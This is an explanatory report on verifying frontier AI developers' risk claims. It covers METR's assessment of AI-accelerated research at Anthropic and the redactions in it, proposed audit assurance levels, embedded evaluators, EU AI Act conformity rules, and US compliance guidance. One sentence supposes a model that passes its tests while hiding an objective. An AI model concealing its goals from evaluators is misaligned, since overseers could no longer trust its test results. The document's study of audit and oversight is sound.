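In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated R&D was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the argument didn't adequately support this conclusion. According to METR, the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it.

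By August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares this public report with the private version, which METR could also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall figure above 2 plausible. Using the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

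The public statement of "less than two" is literally true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.3, and readers could not tell which was closer. METR judged that the report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether each published sentence was accurate would have missed this.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and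 what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR published the review alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model.

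Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

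This estimate doesn't prove the August report wrong, because it describes October, when Anthropic had newer models, and covers every cause of faster progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, still less than 2. METR bases its complaint about the August report on the private figures Anthropic had at the time, which are better evidence.

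Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. Internal data on unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain, and a study of published documents and products would have missed those models.

METR gave some of Anthropic's internal evidence less weight than the rest. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run. But METR also relied on Anthropic for much of its stronger evidence. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun the benchmarks to check their scores, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

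### What Anthropic removed

Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, which bears directly on how dangerous the trend is.

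Anthropic has had different powers over different METR publications. In September, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
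|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, plus some of METR's own tests over ten business days | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part | Minor changes of wording and method, no redactions |
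| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic redacted the most from the study whose evaluators had the deepest access. This makes sense, because evaluators who see no confidential information can't put any in their report. The absence of redactions is therefore poor evidence that a review was good, and readers first need to know what the reviewer saw.

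Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that competitors could use the removed material to speed up their own research, and that it had commercial value. METR thought readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

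McCandlish's defence is plausible, since publishing the details could make the risk worse if they explain how to double the pace of AI research. But the company that decides what is too dangerous to publish has a commercial interest in that decision, and readers can't check individual decisions. METR's list of the gaps helps readers see which conclusions they are taking on trust, much as Zhao's rule that an auditor must name a missing record does.

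### How deep an audit has to go

METR's September evaluation and its November assessment both count as outside scrutiny, but one gave readers far better evidence about Anthropic's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe such differences. The level depends on how much non-public information auditors get, how much of the company they examine and how much they have to rely on what it tells them.

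At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors can mainly assess the properties of a particular system, and they rely heavily on information from the company. Because they largely accept the company's statements, they can't detect a gap between its documents and its practice. If a developer tells them that its filters cover every chat, the auditors will probably repeat the claim in their report.

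At AAL-2, auditors have more access to non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. They also consider risks across the whole company, including those from models that only its staff use. They can detect gaps between documents and practice, but only in the areas they examine. They could have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap if they had examined the filters on contractors' chats, but would probably have missed it if they had spent those weeks on how the company protects its model weights.

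At AAL-3, auditors take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes. Only AAL-4 lets them rule out that the company has deceived them in a way that matters to their conclusions, for instance by hiding a model or a second set of test results. Neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1, and the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon.

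METR's September evaluation looks like AAL-1. The November assessment is closer to AAL-2, because METR saw internal data, interviewed staff and found a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. But it covered only one subject, whereas AAL-2 calls for a broader view of the company's risks. The assessment also took more than half a person-year of METR's time, which gives a rough idea of the effort needed to examine a whole company this closely.

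More access wouldn't settle every dispute, because a rule has to be written clearly before auditors can tell whether a company broke it. If AAL-2 auditors had investigated the Midas Project's allegation, they could have established which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex had and read what OpenAI's staff wrote about the rule before the release. But if those messages showed that two managers had interpreted the rule in opposite ways, the auditors would know what OpenAI did and still be unable to call it a breach.

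Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold, and to expire when a condition is no longer met. A finding about how filters work in July would expire if the company replaced them in August. For matters that change more slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions, they suggest periodic reviews, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents.

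Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and the company behind AIUC-1, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the paper also proposes restrictions on auditors, who would have to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm, and work on standard terms so that developers can't seek out a lenient one. A body modelled on the PCAOB would audit them.

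### The White House accord

AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord contains voluntary commitments on risk monitoring, internal controls and outside assessment. It also calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the findings of the internal teams and outside assessors.

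Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards. Until then, they can test a company against its own policy, as ISO's definition of audit criteria allows. That would show whether the company follows the policy, but not whether the policy is strict enough. A developer with a vague policy would also pass more easily than one with precise limits.

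As Desai objects, the accord does not define assessors' qualifications or independence, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might allow several months of AAL-2 work, while the other might pay for a two-week review of its policies. Both could truthfully announce in December that they had hired an outside auditor, and their customers might not notice the difference.

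Desai thinks an assessor's independence is tested when it finds something serious, such as a security flaw in a frontier model, and the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the scope. She says the assessor must be free to report it anyway. She asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside checks on assessors' work. Rules that favour accredited firms would probably bring business to her firm, Schellman, but the gap in the accord is real, and Brundage and colleagues, who come mostly from research organisations, ask for similar safeguards.

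Desai also argues that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified for all of this work. Evaluators know how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while auditors are used to testing controls and evidence. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters shows why a team might need both, since someone had to know what the filters should block and someone had to think to check whether they were switched on.

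### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He proposed going further than periodic audits by having outside evaluators work inside frontier companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

Placing an evaluator inside the company would meet part of Chiodo's demand that auditors get access to people rather than documents. The evaluator could ask an engineer why a test was cancelled, then ask a colleague the same question an hour later. In METR's interviews, one researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. METR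 could compare these explanations with the data, which it couldn't have done with a written summary from management.

Chiodo calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge, go to staff drinks on Friday and become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

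Chiodo and Edwards also object to the redactions that Amodei's proposal allows. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be made for political and commercial reasons.

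METR's November assessment is an early test of these arguments, and it partly supports both sides. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR published a criticism of the company's risk report, so working closely with staff didn't stop it from criticising them. Anthropic let the unfavourable conclusion stand but removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, on grounds that Amodei's proposal allows. One engagement also can't show whether evaluators would still be as willing to criticise a company after working in its offices for three years.

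Companies could reduce the social problem by rotating evaluators, and the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would make it harder for evaluators to use the post to get a job at the company they evaluate. Finding enough evaluators would be more difficult. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, because he thinks a team cannot audit a role it lacks. If six companies hired such teams at once, they would be competing for people they also want as employees.

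A more practical remedy for the redactions is to share the full report with a limited audience. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a shortened version and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz, who accepts that METR had to allow redactions to get access, wants Congress to subpoena the full report on Anthropic. Regulators or Congress could then check METR's reasoning against the evidence without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

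## When does the law accept documents as proof of risk management?

An auditor judges how strongly a document supports a claim. A law can settle this in advance, either by making the document itself the legal requirement or by specifying what regulators and courts are to conclude from it. Documents that an auditor would consider weak evidence may then be enough to prove compliance.

Seth and Sankarapu call this *legal sufficiency*, and separate it from whether an outsider could check the underlying claim. One of their examples is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but sets no measure of correctness. A vendor of hiring software could arguably comply by highlighting the words in a résumé that seemed to affect the score, even if the highlights didn't accurately show how the model produced that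 score.

### How a law gives a document weight

The simplest method is to require companies to publish a framework, as California's SB 53 does for large frontier developers. Publishing the document fulfils that duty and gives outsiders a text to hold the company to, which is how the Midas Project used OpenAI's framework.

Under self-assessment, a company checks its own product against the law, records the result and may then sell the product. The EU AI Act applies this method to most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment.

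The Act also uses a *presumption of conformity*. If a company follows a recognised standard, authorities start by assuming that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show where the product falls short.

An *affirmative defence* lets a company accused of breaking the law escape liability by proving some further fact, so the burden of proof is on the company. Suppose a statute offered this defence to any employer that "followed" a recognised framework for AI risk. An employer could produce a policy based on the NIST framework within an hour, but it would struggle to prove that its reviewers had kept to the policy all year. If judges took "followed" to mean having the policy, the employer could escape liability without that proof.

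### What the EU will require for high-risk systems

As of December 2026, vendors of hiring software don't yet have to keep the documents that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those duties because the supporting standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

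If a vendor puts a scoring model on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes the model's design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A customer who asks in 2028 for the documents required of high-risk systems might therefore find that the vendor has none and has broken no rule.

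Once the duties apply, a vendor will need three things that bear on evidence: technical documentation, a quality management system and logs.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates the system's compliance and gives authorities enough information to assess and challenge the evidence. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. Outside assessors must accept the form, but they can still reject what the company writes in it.

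The quality management system under Article 17 covers how the vendor works. The 2026 wording lets smaller companies scale it to their size, as long as they keep the rigour needed for their AI systems to comply. A ten-person vendor might have one page on who approves a model update, while a large vendor has a manual. An auditor could test the page just as well as the manual, and perhaps more easily.

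Logs differ from both because the AI system writes them while it runs. Article 12, as Zhao quotes it, concerns what the system can do, requiring that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". A scoring tool could record every score and rejection without recording whether a reviewer opened the application.

The Act also provides for completed checklists. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees much of the Act, must produce a questionnaire for this, possibly with an automated tool. Organisations may refer to or paste in parts of their existing data protection assessment. This saves them from writing the same thing twice, but inspectors will have to check that any pasted passages fit the AI system.

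A provider can decide for itself that a listed use isn't high-risk if it judges that its system poses no significant risk of harm. It has to document that assessment before selling the system and hand it over if a national authority asks. The assessment determines whether the provider has to produce most of the other documents, so authorities should examine it closely even if it's short.

### Who checks the file?

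The Act has two procedures for conformity assessment. Under *Annex VI*, the provider assesses itself. Under *Annex VII*, the provider applies to a *notified body*, an outside assessor designated for the purpose.

| | Self-assessment (Annex VI) | Outside assessment (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The provider verifies that its system meets Article 17 | The notified body assesses it, and returns for periodic audits |
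| Technical documentation | The provider examines it | The notified body examines it and can demand more evidence |
| Tests of the AI system | No test beyond those the provider chose to document | The notified body can order more tests, and must run its own if the provider's don't satisfy it |
| Access to data | The provider has it already | Full access to training, validation and testing data where relevant |
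| Access to the model | The provider has it already | Only if all other reasonable means have failed |
| Result | The provider's own conclusion | A certificate, or a refusal with detailed reasons |

Annex VI also requires the provider to verify that its design process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with the technical documentation. This check is the closest the annex comes to an operating test. A conscientious provider could discover, for instance, that its engineers had stopped running a bias test described in the documentation. For a customer, though, the result is still the provider's own internal evidence.

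An outside assessment is much stronger evidence, although it too starts with documents. A notified body doesn't have to run the system if it finds the provider's tests convincing. The certificate's value as evidence about the AI therefore depends on how easily the body is satisfied, and the provider chooses the body. The Act slightly limits shopping around by requiring the provider to declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, but the provider can still choose the one reputed to be the most lenient.

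The vendor of the employer's scoring software won't face any of this. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that outside assessment is mainly for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, and for products that already need it under other EU laws. For the remaining uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, the provider "shall follow" the internal procedure. The law will therefore accept the vendor's own judgement of its documents, and nobody outside the company has to review them before the product goes on sale, though authorities can still investigate afterwards.

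A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. But for a system that keeps learning in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The vendor could write there that the model will retrain every month on new hiring data and that its accuracy will stay within a stated range. It could then release twelve versions a year without a new assessment, though the range is useful only if somebody measures whether each version stays inside it.

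The Commission can require outside assessment for recruitment and the other self-assessed uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents or reduces harm, and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Lawmakers evidently saw self-assessment as a choice that experience might show to be wrong. To find out, the Commission would need to compare providers' self-assessments with independent tests of the same products, because the providers' own files are in doubt.

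### What following a standard earns

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the EU has recognised for a particular law. Following one is voluntary and gives a company the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers only quality management.

Standards also affect who assesses a biometric system. A maker that has applied harmonised standards may choose to assess its own system. It must use a notified body if it has applied only part of the relevant standard, or if no standard exists and the Commission has published no substitute. A good standard can justify self-assessment because it specifies what to test and what result counts as a pass. Self-assessment is risky if the standard is vague, because the standard is then easier to meet and no outside body reviews the system.

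The Joint Research Centre's insistence on testable requirements therefore matters in law as well as in engineering. An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity by showing that a system fails a test, for example by rejecting more qualified test applicants than the standard allows. But if the standard only requires the provider to "consider" wrongful rejections, the authority has to argue about how much consideration was enough.

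Codes of practice, which the Act uses for general-purpose models and for labelling AI-made content, have less force. The Commission can no longer approve them through a formal implementing act. The European Union removed that power, giving as a reason that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Developers may still rely on a code to show compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Signing a code therefore gives a frontier developer some help in an investigation, but the authority doesn't have to start by assuming that the developer complied.

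The AI Act gives legal effect to something close to an attestation in one area, cybersecurity. Under a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products, manufacturers sign a declaration of conformity. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and meets its essential requirements, the system is also deemed to comply with the AI Act's cybersecurity article, to the extent that the declaration covers what the article requires. A signature isn't enough if the product doesn't meet the requirements, but a false declaration could mislead people about compliance with both laws.

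### The weaker duty to train staff

The original Article 4 required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures that support its development. According to the amending regulation, the duty was relaxed because a strict one didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular.

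The amendment changed the legal question from whether reviewers knew enough to whether their employer supported their learning. This made the same training records better legal evidence, because an attendance list comes close to proving that support, even though it is poor evidence of what reviewers know.

A training record is not complete proof, because the training measures must take into account what staff already know, the context in which they use the system and the people they use it on. An employer can show that it considered these factors by recording why reviewers of job applications took a different course, but not by listing the same course for everyone from the receptionist to the head of recruitment.

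AESIA's *Article 4*, a page from Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces the Commission's answers to companies' questions about how to document courses and other measures. Companies can keep an internal record and don't need a certificate. They also don't have to measure what employees know. A company that copies a programme from the Commission's public collection of examples isn't presumed to comply. The Commission thinks that relying on telling staff to read a system's instructions may often be ineffective and insufficient.

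These answers date from before the amendment. They probably still hold for certificates and measurement, since it would be odd for a weaker duty to require stronger proof. They also mean that the law doesn't require the "Article 4 certificate" a training company might sell, though the certificate may still be useful as a record from an outsider.

The employer has more reason to worry about Article 26, which the 2026 amendments did not change. According to the same answers, it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that the staff who work with them are sufficiently trained to handle them and to provide human oversight. For recruitment, that duty will start on 2 December 2027 with the other high-risk rules. Because "sufficiently trained" describes the reviewers, the employer would be wise to have results from planted applications by then, as well as its class lists.

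A training record may also matter after an incident. Enforcement is up to national authorities, but the Commission says in its answers on the subject that penalties may be more likely if there is proof that an incident happened because staff lacked proper training or guidance. An employer would find it hard to dispute that without a record, though a detailed record might also count against the employer, for instance if it showed that the course never mentioned the fault that caused the harm.

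### Colorado's change of approach

The EU has delayed its rules but kept documents central to them. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's old AI law relied on broad governance duties and impact assessments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The new one requires notices to consumers, explanations after an unfavourable outcome, a right to correct data, and meaningful human review. It applies when automated technology that processes personal data "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the rewrite also omits previously enacted bias audit requirements.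 The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Companies will still have to keep documentation under the new law, but the most important document will now be an explanation sent to the person the decision has just hurt. Impact assessments, by contrast, go into a file that perhaps nobody outside the company opens until there is an investigation. Someone with a degree who reads that the software marked them down for not having one will notice the mistake at once, and no auditor could check individual cases as cheaply.

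Colorado has gained a way to catch individual errors but lost the audits that could have found bias against a whole group. That bias appears only in the totals, and each person sees only one case. A state that wanted reliable evidence of both problems would have kept the audits alongside the explanations.

Companies will also need to prove "meaningful human review." The attorney general is to write regulations for the law, which could specify what a company must record about a review. If they require only the reviewer's name and the date, the record won't show whether the review was careful.

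### Published frameworks and outside audits

Before California passed SB 53, it considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required a safety determination by a third party. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. Seth and Sankarapu see this as a retreat that kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. A defender of SB 53 could answer that few people were qualified to make such a determination in 2025, and that a public framework is a first step towards having something to audit.

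Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes 2026 measures in Illinois, California and Virginia that go further. The group campaigns for such laws and helped with the Illinois and California bills, so its praise for them is unsurprising.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. It requires frontier developers to publish a catastrophic risk framework, update it every year and undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. It also sets rules for what auditors can access, how long records must be kept and what must be published. The access rules matter most to outside readers because they limit how thorough the audit can be.

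California is starting with rules for auditors. AB 1405 sets up a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for organisations that do these audits. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how the state might license auditors. That study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

A register lets the state remove a firm that signs reports without testing anything, as Deepdelver accused Delve's auditors of doing. But staying on the register doesn't show that a firm is competent, and until California's working groups finish, "registered auditor" will mean little more than that the state has a record of the firm.

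The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which it says risk their reputation with every audit they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example is at least as good evidence that this risk doesn't make auditors reliable, because Andersen approved the accounts despite having one of the best reputations in the business and a great deal to lose.

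Mandatory audits can also lead the public to expect too much. Scholars of financial auditing have long studied the gap between what auditors can verify and what readers of accounts expect of them. If an auditor in Illinois finds that a developer followed its own framework, many people will take that to mean the model is safe.

### When is it sensible to require a plan?

A regulator who wants the hypothetical employer to treat applicants fairly has roughly three options. It can prescribe the method, for example by saying that a reviewer must spend four minutes on each rejection. It can prescribe the outcome, for example by saying that the process may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants. Or it can require the employer to study its own risks, write a plan, carry it out and keep records. Policies and training records matter most under this third approach, known as management-based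 regulation.

Having the employer plan its own risk management makes sense where prescribed methods and prescribed outcomes fail. Prescribed methods suit some companies badly and go out of date when the software changes. Prescribed outcomes need somebody who can measure them, which is hard when rejected applicants go to work elsewhere. The employer also knows its own software, staff and workload far better than any official does.

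A regulator who can't measure the outcome will also find it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one. Two employers could submit identical policies even if one's reviewers catch 80% of the software's mistakes and the other's catch 20%. A judge in a discrimination case has the same problem, with less time and usually less technical knowledge, and may be tempted to decide whether the employer discriminated by checking that it has a policy, a committee and a training programme. If courts did this often, employers would learn to invest in the measures that courts can see.

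For many AI systems, outcomes are easier to measure than this argument assumes. A regulator can't rerun last year's job interviews, but it can test the scoring software and have the employer plant wrong rejections among the cases its reviewers check. These tests don't measure what happened to real applicants, but they come much closer than a plan does. The case for accepting documents is therefore weaker for a résumé scorer than for most of the human decisions it replaced, and it is hard to justify the EU's choice of self-assessment for recruitment by saying that nobody can measure the result.

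The EU chose differently for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned the sale of systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A written policy against misuse wouldn't be enough if the system produced the images on request. Legislators could write the rule this way because they could describe the outcome precisely and an authority can check for it.

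For catastrophic risk from frontier models, by contrast, nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate, and a model that passes its tests may still have a hidden objective. Lawmakers therefore have little choice but to ask developers for their plans and reasoning, as they did in SB 53 and the Illinois law. This is where requiring documents is easiest to justify, but it is also where outsiders have the most difficulty verifying them, which is a strong argument for adding auditors with access to the company.

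A law that accepts documents as proof can make them more trustworthy by giving officials the power to check them. The EU's AI Office may now inspect a company's premises, order it to explain an AI system and provide access to it, require it to keep all relevant data and documents, and appoint independent auditors. These powers apply to the systems the Office supervises, mainly those made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. A company that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined for that alone. The risk of a fine gives whoever signs a document a reason to check it, though it doesn't guarantee that the document is accurate.

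Planning duties can also become very expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives the example of the environmental impact statements that US agencies must write before major projects. According to a 2014 government report it cites, the average statement took 1,675 days, and costs ranged from $250,000 to $2 million. A duty of that size for every model update would be unworkable, and companies would probably meet it by copying the previous statement.

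O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to lower such costs by running evaluations, compiling reports and monitoring for incidents. They suggest that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. They also propose that proper use of such AI may count as evidence that a company complied.

Whether the law should accept the software's records as proof of risk management depends on what the software does. If it tests each new version of a scoring model on a fixed set of applications and stores the results where the vendor can't edit them, a regulator has dated evidence about the product and can repeat the tests. If it writes the vendor's policies and fills in its checklists, the regulator may get documents that nobody at the company has reviewed, as the FDA did at Purolea. A legislature that adopts the proposal should say which of these uses it means to reward.

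## How do enforcement bodies treat policies and training records?

Enforcement bodies often read a company's documents only after something has gone wrong. They then decide whether the company made a serious attempt to prevent the harm or did little more than write the documents. US federal prosecutors have a published list of questions to help them make this judgment, and the Justice Department added guidance on AI in December 2026.

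### What US prosecutors ask about a programme

When federal prosecutors investigate a company for a crime, they look at its *compliance programme* (the rules, training, reporting channels and checks meant to keep its staff within the law). The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions they may ask. The answers can affect whether they charge the company, how much it pays and what it must promise in a settlement. According to the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance, this version still guided assessments in 2026.

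Prosecutors start by asking whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. An auditor would call the first question a design test and the third close to an operating test. The second is partly about budgets, such as whether the hypothetical employer pays for enough hours of review.

Lawyers call a programme that exists mainly in documents a *paper programme*. To identify one, prosecutors ask who has used each document and what changed because of it, as the guidance contains no single test. For a code of conduct, they may ask whether the company tracks which policies its staff open. For a misconduct hotline, they may ask whether anyone has called it and whether the company has tested it by following a report from start to finish. For an outside contractor, they may ask whether the contractor does the work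 described in the contract.

The questions about training cover much more than attendance. The table applies some of them to the hypothetical employer and gives a weak and a strong answer to each.

| What prosecutors may ask | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company tailor the training to high-risk staff? | One course list for everybody | A separate course for reviewers, with the reasons for it |
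| Did staff learn the material? | An attendance list | Test scores for each reviewer |
| What happened to people who failed the test? | No record | Dates of their retraining, and who did their reviews in the meantime |
| Did the course cover earlier incidents? | The title "AI training" | Exercises based on applications that the software wrongly rejected |
| Did the training affect behaviour? | A survey in which staff rate the course | The share of planted errors that trained and untrained reviewers caught |

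A company can easily give a poor answer to the last question without meaning to, for example by sending a chart showing that staff made fewer mistakes after a course. The phishing study at UC San Diego Health shows why prosecutors should ask what the company compared the trained staff with.

The Department of Justice doesn't use a rigid formula or set a pass mark when it assesses compliance programmes. This makes it harder for companies to satisfy prosecutors by completing a checklist, and it lets prosecutors expect less of a small firm than of a bank. But two prosecutors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and a company can't prove in advance that its programme is good enough. So if a supplier tells a customer that its programme "meets Justice Department guidance", nobody can check that claim.

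### The questions about AI

The September 2024 version includes questions about AI. Prosecutors may ask how a company assesses the effect of AI on its ability to obey criminal law, how it trains staff to use the technology, whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes, and whether the company monitors the system's reliability. Nicole Argentieri, then a senior official in the Criminal Division, said in remarks quoted in NAVEX's *Criminal Division’s Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* that prosecutors would also look at whether a company tests its technology to see if it works as intended.

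One of the most useful questions is what human baseline a company compares its AI against. Suppose the hypothetical employer's software rejects 36 of 1,000 test applications from qualified people. The employer could ask recruiters to assess the same applications without the software. If they reject 80, the software makes fewer of these mistakes than the people it replaced, but if they reject 10, the employer has made its hiring worse, even though 36 may be within its policy's limit. The policy and training records wouldn't show which is the case.

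Prosecutors may also ask whether a company's documents are kept up to date, including whether its periodic risk review is a "snapshot" or draws on continuous access to operational data.

### Can the company reconstruct what its AI did?

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memo, supplementing the 2024 guidance, on companies that develop or use AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) illustrates the memo's main demand with an AI agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the other company and books the order overnight. If the deal leads to an investigation, prosecutors are to ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, what warnings they had, and what the agent did.

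This is close to the proof drill that Bouzoukas proposes, except that the company doesn't choose the case or the date. According to Robinson, the memo's sample questions include whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. An agent's own log would be a poor answer, so for the overnight order the company would also want its mail gateway's record of the email, the ordering system's entry and whatever the supplier received.

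A company can also write its policy into an AI agent's settings, with instructions such as "follow the law". Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that, under Blanche's memo, such instructions and technical permissions are not enough "by themselves" to establish that a programme is effective. This is sensible, because neither shows what the agent did. Prosecutors are also to examine what work the company delegated, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks.

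Under *zero data retention*, the provider of an AI model doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers, although providers make various exceptions. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's choice of this arrangement was reasonable given the risks, and whether it kept other evidence. The firm in Zhao's example might have a good answer, because its authorisation server and mail gateway could show who approved an attachment and where it went, even if nobody kept the agent's prompts. A company that used a chatbot to decide on refunds and stored only the final payments would have a much weaker answer.

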